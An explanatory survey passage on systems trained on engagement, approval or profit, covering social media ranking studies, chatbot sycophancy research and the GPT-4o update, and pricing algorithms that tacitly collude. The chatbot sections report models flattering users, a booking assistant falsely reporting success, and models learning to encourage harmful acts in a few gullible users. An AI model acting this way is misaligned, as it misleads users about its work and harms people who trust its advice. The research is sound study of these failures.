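*Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike*, the researchers' own account in Fast Company Middle East, reports that the mismatch was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans. It attributes the difference to Democrats objecting more to the posts they reply to. Epstein was less certain when he spoke to 404 Media, and said that X might have more right-wing content.

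The study was observational, so it can't establish that replies caused the mismatch. Some people may also want to see posts that conflict with their values, because they enjoy an argument or think they ought to hear from the other side.

Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, largely accepted the explanation about replies but said it was out of date. He wrote in August 2026 that angry replies had been the largest contributor to ragebait (posts written to provoke people into responding). X had since given predicted replies a "15x boost" on friends' posts, which he said cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. In JOPR's reading of the code, the change adds 15 to the usual weight of 5 when two users follow each other, making it four times as large. Whichever figure is right, the change is a sensible attempt to make predicted replies a better measure of what users want, because replies to friends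 are less likely to be angry.

### Three feeds on Bluesky

Outside researchers usually can't control a platform's ranking, but Bluesky, a smaller social network, lets anyone build a feed. William Brady of Northwestern University and his colleagues built three feeds and randomly assigned 2,000 users to them for eight weeks around the 2024 US election. One feed was based on engagement, one was chronological, and the third, called "diversified extremity," reduced the influence of extreme users and people who post constantly (Northwestern University, *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*).

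The engagement feed showed roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election and nearly 80% more after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) puts the post-election increase for political posts alone at 57.3%. Nearly a quarter of all Bluesky posts were political and 6% were toxic. If the chronological feed had the same share of political posts, about two in five posts on the engagement feed were political.

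Users of the engagement feed also thought their network was more hostile to the other party, and they judged its norms about toxic posts less accurately. Kellogg Insight reports that users thought others were less tolerant of toxic posts than they really were, but in the press release Brady describes the opposite error.

The diversified feed showed people less toxic content than the engagement feed, and after the election its users reported enjoying Bluesky more. This is evidence against the idea that people would be bored without the posts that provoke the most engagement. It's less clear why toxicity fell. Brady told Kellogg Insight that the feed involved no decisions about content, but the press release describes it as lowering the probability of toxic posts. If the press release is right, part of the reduction was built into the feed's design.

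The engagement feed didn't significantly change how much its users posted, liked or shared, and hardly anyone in the study engaged with toxic posts. Small groups write most of the extreme content and supply most of the engagement with it. A ranking that pools everyone's engagement then spreads that content to people who never asked for it. The engagement may reveal what those small groups want, but they aren't the people looking at the feed, so revealed preference fails here for a different reason than in Kleinberg and colleagues' model.

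### The 2020 election experiments

In the largest early tests, changing how feeds were ranked made little difference to users' political attitudes, even if engagement ranking shows people angrier politics. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta altered the Facebook and Instagram feeds of consenting users. One experiment replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one. Others removed reshared posts, showed fewer posts from like-minded sources, or removed political advertising. None had a detectable effect on affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other.

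These results count against any claim that an engagement feed continually makes its users more partisan and that switching it off would quickly undo the damage. The chronological feed substantially changed the political content people saw, so a weak intervention doesn't explain the null result. Milli and colleagues asked people how they felt immediately after each tweet, and those feelings may well fade. But attitudes are different from satisfaction. Someone can regret an hour of angry videos without changing their mind about either party, so the Meta results don't show that engagement measures what users want.

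A later experiment also suggests caution. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026, *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*) randomly assigned 4,965 American X users to the algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Before the experiment, 76% of them had been using the algorithmic feed.

Switching people from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one raised their engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved their views on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching algorithmic-feed users to the chronological feed had no comparable effect. Neither change affected polarisation or party loyalty.

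Gauthier and colleagues trace the difference partly to the accounts people follow. New users of the algorithmic feed started following conservative activists, and people tend to keep following such accounts after the algorithm is switched off. The list of followed accounts carries past results forward, much like an agent's memory. An experiment that only switches an algorithm off could miss an effect that happened years earlier.

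This doesn't prove that Facebook's algorithm had such an effect in the years before 2020. X is a different platform, and its users had chosen their original feeds, so the people who switched the algorithm on may have been easier to influence than those who switched it off. But the finding complicates comparisons with a chronological feed, including the Twitter audit, because the algorithm may already have influenced whom people follow and therefore what their chronological feed shows.

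### One user at a time

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and longer test of alternatives in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. For up to six months around the 2024 election, a browser extension showed 9,386 people either the usual ranking on Facebook, Reddit and X or one of five others. These favoured material such as reliable news or posts likely to appeal to both parties.

On average, the alternatives reduced polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. This effect is very small, but it includes a fall of about 1.5 degrees, on a 100-point scale, in the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties. That gap has grown by an average of 0.6 degrees a year over recent decades. Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and time on Reddit by 0.2, while time on X rose by 0.32. An earlier experiment on X, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters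 affective polarization* (2024), also changed polarisation without significantly changing engagement.

However, participants in the larger study reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, and their well-being didn't change. A ranking can be slightly better for society without users liking it more.

Randomised experiments of this kind are good evidence about what happens when one person's feed changes and the rest of the platform stays the same, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if everyone's feed changed. Suppose 20% of posts are angry and a new ranking halves that share in the feeds it orders. In an experiment on a few thousand people, 10% of the posts each participant sees are angry. If the whole platform adopts the ranking, writers may notice that angry posts get less attention and write half as many, so the share readers see falls to 5%.

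Stray and colleagues expect larger benefits from a platform-wide change, partly for this reason. But writers could also find new ways to provoke people that the ranking fails to catch, which would shrink the benefit. An experiment can't show which outcome is more likely if its treatment and control groups both read posts by writers who are still responding to the old ranking. A longer experiment would reveal slow changes in readers' habits, but even a long-term holdout, which keeps some users on the old feed for months or years, leaves them reading posts by writers who have adapted to the new one.

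Writers on X appear to have adapted to the weight on replies. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, a user who read the public code, found that X added labels in November 2026 for posts that push people to reply. The code describes a rule that gives labelled posts no credit for predicted replies, though Mick couldn't confirm that X had switched it on.

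## Chatbots trained on the approval of their users

A chatbot writes a new answer for each user and can fit it to what that user has just said, whereas a social media feed chooses among posts that other people have written. If developers train the chatbot on users' approval, agreeing with people and praising them can become an easy way to score well. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for excessive agreement, flattery or validation.

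### From a thumbs-up to a reward

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains the models behind ChatGPT. Developers start with a model already trained on a large body of text, then fine-tune it on examples of ideal responses. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, and the training program rates them using several reward signals and makes highly rated responses more likely.

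The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave), and whether users like it. Which answer gets rewarded depends on the weight of each signal. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has a fifth of the weight, the frank answer scores higher overall, by 0.74 to 0.66. If approval has two-fifths, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68. The flattering answer comes out ahead whenever approval has more than a third of the weight, even if nobody intended that.

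Users usually rate a chatbot's answer by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that developers have good reasons to want these clicks, which are free, keep arriving and reflect the satisfaction that a company already wants to increase. A developer who repeatedly releases a model, collects the clicks and retrains on them creates a feedback loop.

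### How an answer can change its own rating

A thermometer's reading doesn't depend on whether the thermometer enjoyed the weather. A person who rates an answer has just read it, and the answer may have changed their mood, their beliefs or their plans. Williams and colleagues describe several ways this can make the rating misleading:

- People may prefer answers that support their own views.
- They rate an answer now, although its bad effects may come later.
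- They often can't see what the chatbot did. If it fails to book a flight but reports success, the customer may give it a thumbs-up before finding out.
- Some people may deliberately reward harmful answers in order to encourage more of them.

A chatbot's answers can also persuade the users who rate them. Suppose somebody asks whether a quarrel was their fault, and the chatbot says it wasn't. If they believe this, they will think the answer was accurate and rate it accordingly. The lender in the earlier example had a similar problem, because its predictions changed the defaults it used to check those predictions.

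Williams and colleagues cite a study in which training on human feedback also led models to mislead paid raters about factual and coding questions. But a model normally has no information about the particular rater, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. Users reveal a lot about themselves in conversation, which lets a model learn different tricks for different people.

Training on approval is probably not the only source of sycophancy. Models also learn from human writing, and in 2024 Williams and colleagues considered it somewhat unclear how much sycophancy came from that writing and how much from reinforcement learning.

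### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data and an extra reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Clicks can favour agreeable answers, so they probably amplified the shift. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that removed one change at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much the clicks contributed.

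The update generally did well in offline evaluations, which score a model's answers to fixed sets of questions on subjects such as maths and coding. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing it with the old one, and those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test specifically for sycophancy, so the company had to weigh good test results against a few people's impressions. It released the update, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

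The A/B test was not much of an independent check. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, and usage, and the training had just given extra weight to those ratings. A model that had learned to please users would probably do well in both the training and the test. On 29 April, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

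Hill and Valentino-DeVries of the New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025). Four of them said that users in the A/B test preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model of social media, return visits looked like a better measure than time spent, but in this test they also favoured the sycophantic version.

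The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both could be true if the discussion never became part of the formal tests.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Users immediately complained and posted examples. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that one user jokingly proposed opening a cafe that served soggy cereal, and ChatGPT answered that the plan had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation). On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day.

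This was mainly a measurement gap. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, so OpenAI's written objective ruled out the behaviour that its signals rewarded.

### What OpenAI has done since

OpenAI promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when the A/B test looks good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to testers' impressions, consider letting volunteers try some models early, and announce even small updates.

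The rollback fixed only part of the problem. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the restored version, from late March, was also sycophantic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained about "the last couple of" updates. The company did not go back further because it did not want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding.

Sanmi Koyejo, who leads a research group on trustworthy AI at Stanford, told Fortune (2025) that fully addressing sycophancy would probably require substantial changes to training. OpenAI later took this approach with GPT-5, released in August 2025. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal because system prompts have a more limited effect than training.

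On a fixed set of conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model and 0.040 for its reasoning model. In early A/B tests with real users, sycophantic answers became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. OpenAI gave no absolute rates for these users.

The fall on the fixed set is weaker evidence than it looks, because once a score is a training reward, a model can improve on it by avoiding only the flattery that the scorer detects. Results from real conversations are more convincing because they cover what people actually ask, but a scorer that misses some kinds of flattery on the fixed set would miss them there too.

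In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reported a further update, made with more than 170 mental health experts. The update led to 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards in sensitive conversations. The company also added tests for emotional reliance on the chatbot.

Before releasing a later model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI tried out a check based on recent conversations with an earlier model. It removed identifying details, had the new model rewrite the last answer in each conversation, and automatically labelled the results for safety problems. This is closer to real use than a fixed list of questions. But everything before the last answer still comes from conversations with the old model, so the check can't show how a long conversation with the new one would have gone. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist whose lab helped compare GPT-5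 with GPT-4o, found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems but unable to pick up harmful patterns over long conversations.

### Siding with people in a quarrel

Approval is a poor training signal for advice if people give higher ratings to answers that wrongly take their side. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how often chatbots take the user's side, then tested whether people rate answers higher when they do so wrongly.

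They gave three sets of messages to 11 models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash:

- On 3,027 requests for personal advice, human replies endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 39% of the time. The models' average was 47 percentage points higher.
- On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and where the community's verdict was that they had, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.
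- On 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as deceiving somebody, the models endorsed the action 47% of the time.

According to the paper's summary, models affirm users "50% more than humans do". That figure appears to be an average of the 47 and 51 percentage point gaps. On the advice questions alone, the models affirmed users more than twice as often as humans did.

These rates include only answers that clearly endorsed or rejected the action. That left 885 of the 3,027 advice questions for the typical model, but Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted the other answers in different ways. They ran the tests between March and August 2025, so the rates don't describe today's models.

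Two experiments with 1,604 Americans then tested how such answers affect people. The researchers preregistered both, publishing their plans beforehand. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute taken from the Reddit forum and read either GPT-4o's reply taking their side or a rewritten reply telling them they were in the wrong. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with a chatbot instructed to treat their actions as either justified or unjustified.

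The table shows how people who got the agreeable answers differed from those who got the critical ones. Points are on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 points (62%) | +1.04 points (25%) |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.45 points (28%) | −0.49 points (10%) |
| Rating of the answer's quality | +9% | +9% |
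| Trust in the chatbot's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in its morals | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again | +13% | +13% |

The experiments establish that taking somebody's side changes their view of a dispute and earns a higher rating. It is less certain that the agreeable answers made people worse than they would have been without advice, because everyone in the comparison group heard criticism, which could have made them more apologetic than usual. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group, partly because people tended to read neutral answers as approval. In the live conversations, nobody knew who had been at fault, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The results also concern what people said they would do. To look more closely at behaviour, the researchers examined messages that participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. Among people who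 had read critical answers, 75% apologised or admitted fault, against 50% of those who had read agreeable ones.

When they published the work in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) added an experiment with 801 people, some of whom believed a human had written the reply. People rated the same replies lower when they thought an AI had written them, but the replies influenced their judgement of the dispute just as much. Labelling advice as AI-written is therefore unlikely to help much. Changing the tone may not help either, because warm and neutral wording had similar effects on people's judgements.

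Participants often described the agreeable chatbot as objective or fair. This makes the ratings harder to fix by asking better questions, because users who believe they received an honest assessment will say so even when asked specifically about honesty.

### The incentive for developers

Suppose a company runs an A/B test on two versions of a chatbot that differ only in how readily they take the user's side. If its customers act as the participants said they would, the more agreeable version will win, with better ratings and more return visits. If the company then trains on those ratings, the next version will be even more agreeable. The company would need a separate reason to give up these gains. Part of the harm falls on the other person in the quarrel, who never rates the chatbot.

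OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days and trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic. Public complaints evidently push developers to reduce flattery, at least when it is absurd enough for people to notice and share. The experiments measured people's reactions after a single reply or conversation, so they can't show whether users eventually tire of constant agreement.

But the commercial pressure returned. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a list of goals, including raising the number of daily users by 5% before the end of the year. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company pays attention to return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. Platforms make the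 same revealed-preference argument for engagement, but sycophancy weakens it because people also return for agreement that may do them no good.

Cheng and colleagues doubt that the market will solve sycophancy by itself. They propose that regulators require developers to test for it before release, and that developers train for longer-term results as well as immediate satisfaction. Longer-term results are much harder to collect, because a company can record a thumbs-up immediately but may never find out whether two friends made up.

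### Competing for an audience

Companies that compete for approval may each find it harder to hold back. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, simulated this pressure with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches, political campaign statements, and social media posts about news stories, with instructions to stay faithful to the source material. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played 20 characters who each read two competing messages and chose one.

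El and Zou trained each model in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate the messages that most characters chose. In text feedback, it also learned to predict what the characters thought of each message. They then tested the models on new material and used GPT-4o to look for harmful content.

The table combines their results for success and harm. A win rate of 50% means the audience liked the trained model no better than the original. The other rows show the percentage of messages with each problem, followed by the relative change from the original model.

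| Measure (%) | Qwen, original | Qwen, fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, original | Llama, fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sales:** win rate | 50 | 50.1 | 50.5 | 50 | 56.3 | 55.9 |
| Misrepresentation | 0.91 | 1.43 (+57%) | 1.27 (+40%) | 2.28 | 2.41 (+6%) | 2.60 (+14%) |
| **Elections:** win rate | 50 | 52.4 | 53.0 | 50 | 54.2 | 54.9 |
| Populist language | 26.69 | 30.01 (+12%) | 29.87 (+12%) | 23.02 | 24.45 (+6%) | 24.97 (+8%) |
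| Disinformation | 5.70 | 6.97 (+22%) | 7.23 (+27%) | 5.08 | 6.41 (+26%) | 6.41 (+26%) |
| **Social media:** win rate | 50 | 55.4 | 57.5 | 50 | 52.8 | 52.4 |
| Unsafe encouragement | 1.60 | 1.69 (+6%) | 1.86 (+16%) | 0.98 | 1.24 (+27%) | 1.37 (+40%) |
| Disinformation | 1.66 | 3.97 (+139%) | 4.79 (+189%) | 7.78 | 6.64 (−15%) | 5.53 (−29%) |

Most harms rose, but many of the absolute changes were small. The largest relative increase, 189%, amounted to about three more posts in every hundred containing disinformation. For Llama, disinformation on social media fell under both training methods while its posts became more popular, so winning over an audience doesn't always require more falsehood. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading with hardly any gain in popularity, so greater success can't fully explain the extra deception. Some of it may come from the additional training itself.

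The paper's abstract pairs gains with harms that don't always belong together:

- For sales, it sets a 6.3% gain beside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The gain comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning and the harm from Llama with text feedback. With fine-tuning, the rise was 5.7%.
- For elections, it sets a 4.9% gain beside 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist language. The gain comes from Llama with text feedback, and both harms come from Qwen with fine-tuning, which gained only 2.4 points.
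- For social media, the 7.5% gain and both harms come from the same model and method, Qwen with text feedback.

El and Zou kept these pairs in their abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. The gains are percentage points above an even split of the simulated votes, not increases in sales or votes.

The 14% rise in deceptive marketing is especially uncertain. It amounts to about one extra misleading pitch in 300. El and Zou averaged three rounds of scoring by GPT-4o, and in two of those rounds the original and trained models had the same rate, 2.54%.

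"Disinformation" also has a narrow meaning here, because GPT-4o checked only for numbers and quantitative claims that were missing from the source. One flagged post reported 80 deaths in a bombing, while the source article reported at least 78. The check would miss a false claim that didn't contain a number.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with characters defined by traits such as age, education and income instead of by life stories. Populist language increased again for both models and both methods, but on average election disinformation did not change and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The increase in populist language is therefore the most consistent result. Real audiences might behave differently, since they can check claims elsewhere and punish a seller who makes things up.

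### Users who are easier to sway

An audience that votes as a group rewards whatever most of its members like, but a chatbot that talks to people one at a time can learn to treat a few of them differently. Williams and colleagues showed this in simulations in November 2024, five months before the GPT-4o update.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developers had already trained to be safe. Other language models simulated the users and rated its answers, and the researchers retrained it on those ratings over several rounds. When all the simulated users gave feedback that a model could exploit, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. A booking assistant learned to report success when the booking had failed. In conversations resembling therapy, the model encouraged simulated users who wanted to use drugs or steal.

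The researchers then changed the therapy conversations so that only a minority of users rewarded this encouragement. The background information suggested that these users were gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot. Even when these users made up 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It also learned to do this when the background information didn't mention gullibility.

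Training finds this strategy because it earns the most approval. Suppose 98 of 100 users give a thumbs-up only to sound advice, and the other two only to encouragement. Giving everyone sound advice earns 98 thumbs-up, giving everyone encouragement earns two, and fitting the answer to the user earns all 100. To the company, the harmful change from sound advice for everyone to fitted answers looks like a two-point improvement in satisfaction.

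Average test scores can miss it as well. With 2% of users exploitable, the trained model did no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. The attempted repairs had mixed results:

- Adding ordinary safety training, even as three-quarters of the data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations. It did improve the test scores, which could give developers false confidence.
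- Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. But when this stopped the booking assistant from lying about failed bookings, the assistant learned to talk customers out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

The researchers designed the simulated users to reward harmful answers, so the experiments can't show how often real people do this. They do show that a model can learn to give such answers even when only a small share of users reward them. ChatGPT's memory of past conversations could supply the kind of personal detail that the model in the experiments relied on. OpenAI has seen cases where memory made the effects of sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that this happens broadly.

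After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 people according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. They also identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. Neither figure establishes that the chatbot caused the illness, since some people would have become ill anyway. The cases also can't show whether training on approval produced the answers those people received.

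Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits by late November 2025. In one, filed that August, the parents of a California teenager allege that sycophancy was a design feature of ChatGPT and contributed to their son's suicide. After they sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations and said it was working to make the chatbot "more supportive in moments of crisis".

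## Pricing and trading algorithms that learn from profit

Profit is close to what most firms want, whereas thumbs-up clicks are only a rough guide to whether a chatbot has helped anyone. A program that sets prices and learns from profit can therefore do exactly what its owner hoped. But the public wants competition to keep prices in shops close to costs. In financial markets, it wants prices that reflect what assets are worth, and liquidity, which means that people can buy or sell quickly without moving the price much.

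Competition normally makes the pursuit of profit push prices down, because a shop that charges too much loses customers to a cheaper one. This stops happening if pricing programs learn that undercutting a rival is unprofitable. From the public's point of view, this is a specification gap, because each program's written objective is its owner's profit. Measuring that profit more accurately would not narrow the gap.

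### Learning not to undercut

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated a market with two sellers. In each period, the sellers set their prices at the same time, each choosing from 15 options. Customers tend to buy the cheaper product, though some prefer one seller's version, and some buy nothing if both are expensive.

Each seller used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table with an estimated long-run value for each price it could charge in each situation. A situation here is the pair of prices from the period before, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 situations and 3,375 entries. After every period, the program updates one entry:

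new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × best value available next period)

The learning rate, α, determines how much weight new experience gets, and δ is the weight on future profit (0.95 in the main experiment). The program usually charges the price with the highest value but sometimes tries one at random, with these random trials becoming less frequent over time. The two programs could not exchange messages, had no instructions to cooperate and started with no knowledge of the market.

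Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome with a profit-gain index:

Δ = (π − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ)

Here π is the average profit per firm, πᴺ is the profit under ordinary competition, and πᴹ is the profit if the firms set prices together like a monopoly. If a firm would earn $100 a day in competition and $200 in a monopoly, an index of 85% means it earns $185.

Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and amount of random exploration, the average index ranged from 70% to 90%. But the high prices could have been a mistake if neither program had learned that cutting its price would be profitable. To test this, Calvano and colleagues waited until prices had settled, forced one program to cut its price for a single period, and watched how the other responded.

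When one program was forced to cut its price after both had been charging 1.78 (each unit cost 1 to make), the other cut its own price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54. Prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the first program's future profits by 3% to 4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. Economists call this pattern punishment, and they call it tacit collusion when punishment keeps prices high without any agreement.

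Two further checks support that reading. Punishment can deter only a seller that remembers past prices and gives weight to later profits. When the researchers removed the programs' memory, the index was low, and when they cut δ to 0.35, it fell to 16%. The programs in the main experiment also played nearly as well as they could. In about half of the sessions, neither program could have gained by changing its strategy while the other's stayed the same, and the average loss from imperfect play was 0.2%.

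### How far the simulation carries over

With settings in the middle of the range, prices took an average of 850,000 periods to settle, or about eight years if each period lasted five minutes. Calvano and colleagues respond to the concern about slow learning that profits start to rise much earlier and that firms could train their programs in a simulation beforehand. But when they paired trained programs with new opponents, the index dropped from 85% to about 20%, so most of what a program had learned worked only with its old partner. The index then regained most of that loss in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

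The simplified market is a less serious objection than it first appears, because high profits survived most of the complications that the researchers added:

| Change to the market | Profit-gain index |
|---|---|
| Main experiment, two sellers | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| One seller's costs a quarter of the other's | 71% |
| Demand that varies at random | 70–80% |
| A seller that enters and leaves at random | Under 60% |

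But they added these one at a time, and a real market has several at once. They also left out lasting changes in a single firm's costs. If costs did change this way, a seller who saw a rival's price fall would have to guess whether the rival was undercutting or had found a cheaper supplier, which would make it harder to punish only undercutting.

Other economists question whether the programs collude. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) cites several studies in which prices that looked collusive came from too little exploration or from the design of the learning rule. Whether a program also learns from the profits it would have made at other prices can determine whether prices end up competitive. Calvano and colleagues have a reasonable answer for their own experiment, because they directly observed the programs punishing price cuts. Customers pay the same high price either way, but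 the remedy differs. More exploration or a better learning rule would fix high prices caused by poor learning, but could make real collusion more stable.

### Petrol stations in Germany

The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, which must publish their prices. Machine-learning pricing software became widely available to them in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) compared stations that adopted it with those that didn't.

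No public record shows which stations use such software, so the researchers inferred it from behaviour, using a method that Clark and Ershov (2023) explain in an article also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The researchers looked for sudden changes in four things: how often a station changed its price each day, how fast it responded to competitors, and how strongly it responded to oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if the sharpest changes in at least two of these fell within the same four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, mostly in the summer of 2017.

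Stations that buy software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits. The study therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software to predict whether each of its stations had. A brand's head office may subsidise new technology for reasons unrelated to conditions at any one station. By this method, adoption raised margins (price minus costs) by about 15%.

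Assad and colleagues found that adopting the software did not raise margins at stations with no local competitors. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it, and then by almost 40%, which would be about 4 cents on a margin of 10 cents a litre. This suggests that the software raised margins by weakening competition. Other ways of raising margins, such as charging more at times of day when drivers care less about price, would also have been open to stations with no competitors.

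Where every station had adopted pricing software, stations also became more likely to cut prices immediately after a competitor did, but no more likely to follow a price increase. This resembles the punishment in the simulation, but it could also be ordinary price matching by software that reacts faster than a person. In either case, a competitor gains little from cutting its price.

This is strong evidence that the software reduced competition, but weaker evidence that separate programs learned to collude. Nobody outside the firms knows which products the stations bought or how those products learn. If competing stations bought the same product, its supplier could have coordinated their prices through shared data. The brand-level method would also give misleading results if head offices changed their pricing in other ways when they promoted the software. Clark and Ershov say they know of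 no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the firms.

### High prices without threats

Competition law mostly targets explicit agreements, so it barely covers programs that arrive at high prices separately. Calvano and colleagues suggest that regulators could obtain a firm's program and test it in a simulated market, which they can't do with a human manager. Clark and Ershov propose flagging any program that keeps prices high by punishing price cuts.

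A test that looks for threats in sellers' programs could miss a lot. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) proved in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* that prices can end up well above the competitive level even if neither seller's program contains a threat. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) covers similar recent findings, which apply even to quite simple programs.

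In one model, one seller uses a no-regret algorithm, which over many rounds earns on average nearly as much as the best single price would have earned against its rival's actual prices. Such an algorithm is an ordinary way to learn from profit and has no built-in plan for punishing a rival.

Suppose two sellers offer the same product, which costs nothing to make, to a customer who will pay up to $10. Prices are in whole dollars, and the cheaper seller gets the sale. Ordinary competition would leave the price at no more than $2. But the second seller charges either $5 or $10, at random with equal probability, whatever the first seller does.

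The first seller can win every sale at $4, which earns $4 a round. At $9 it wins only half the sales but earns $4.50 a round, so it learns to charge $9. The customer then pays $5 half the time and $9 the other half, for an average of $7.

The second seller earns $2.50 a round. It could earn more for a while by charging $8 every time, but the first seller would learn to charge $7 and take all the sales, so the second seller has a reason to keep its random prices. Those prices never respond to the first seller, so they can't threaten it. Even if the second seller picked any price from $1 to $10 with equal chance, the first seller would learn to charge $5, and the average sale price would be $4.

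The general theorem covers any no-regret algorithm for the first seller and any policy for the second that earns at least as much as random pricing. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also found a pair of such strategies that leads to prices near the monopoly level and gives neither seller a reason to switch algorithms. The proof is about a simplified market, so it can't show how often real prices rise this way. But it means that banning programs that punish price cuts would not guarantee competitive prices.

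### Language models as sellers

Firms can now ask a language model to set prices, which removes much of the training delay in Calvano and colleagues' experiment. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that the older learning programs often needed long training and that competitors might be able to exploit them. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-4 models were told to maximise long-run profit in a similar two-seller game lasting 300 periods. According to Lee's summary, they quickly reached prices above the competitive level, small changes in the prompt's wording affected how far prices rose, and the models' written plans mentioned a wish to avoid price wars.

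The sellers in most of these experiments were identical, which may make it easier for each to anticipate the others. Lee tested this in September 2026 with the cheapest model from each of four makers: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. Four sellers set prices for 200 periods, and Lee ran each mix of models 20 times. The models' weights never changed. Each model saw past results in a table of the last 20 periods and in short notes it wrote for itself.

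The competitive price in this market is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. The figures below are averages over the last 50 periods, and a run counts as settled if prices changed in no more than five of those periods.

| Sellers | Profit-gain index | Average price | Settled runs (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 | 19 |
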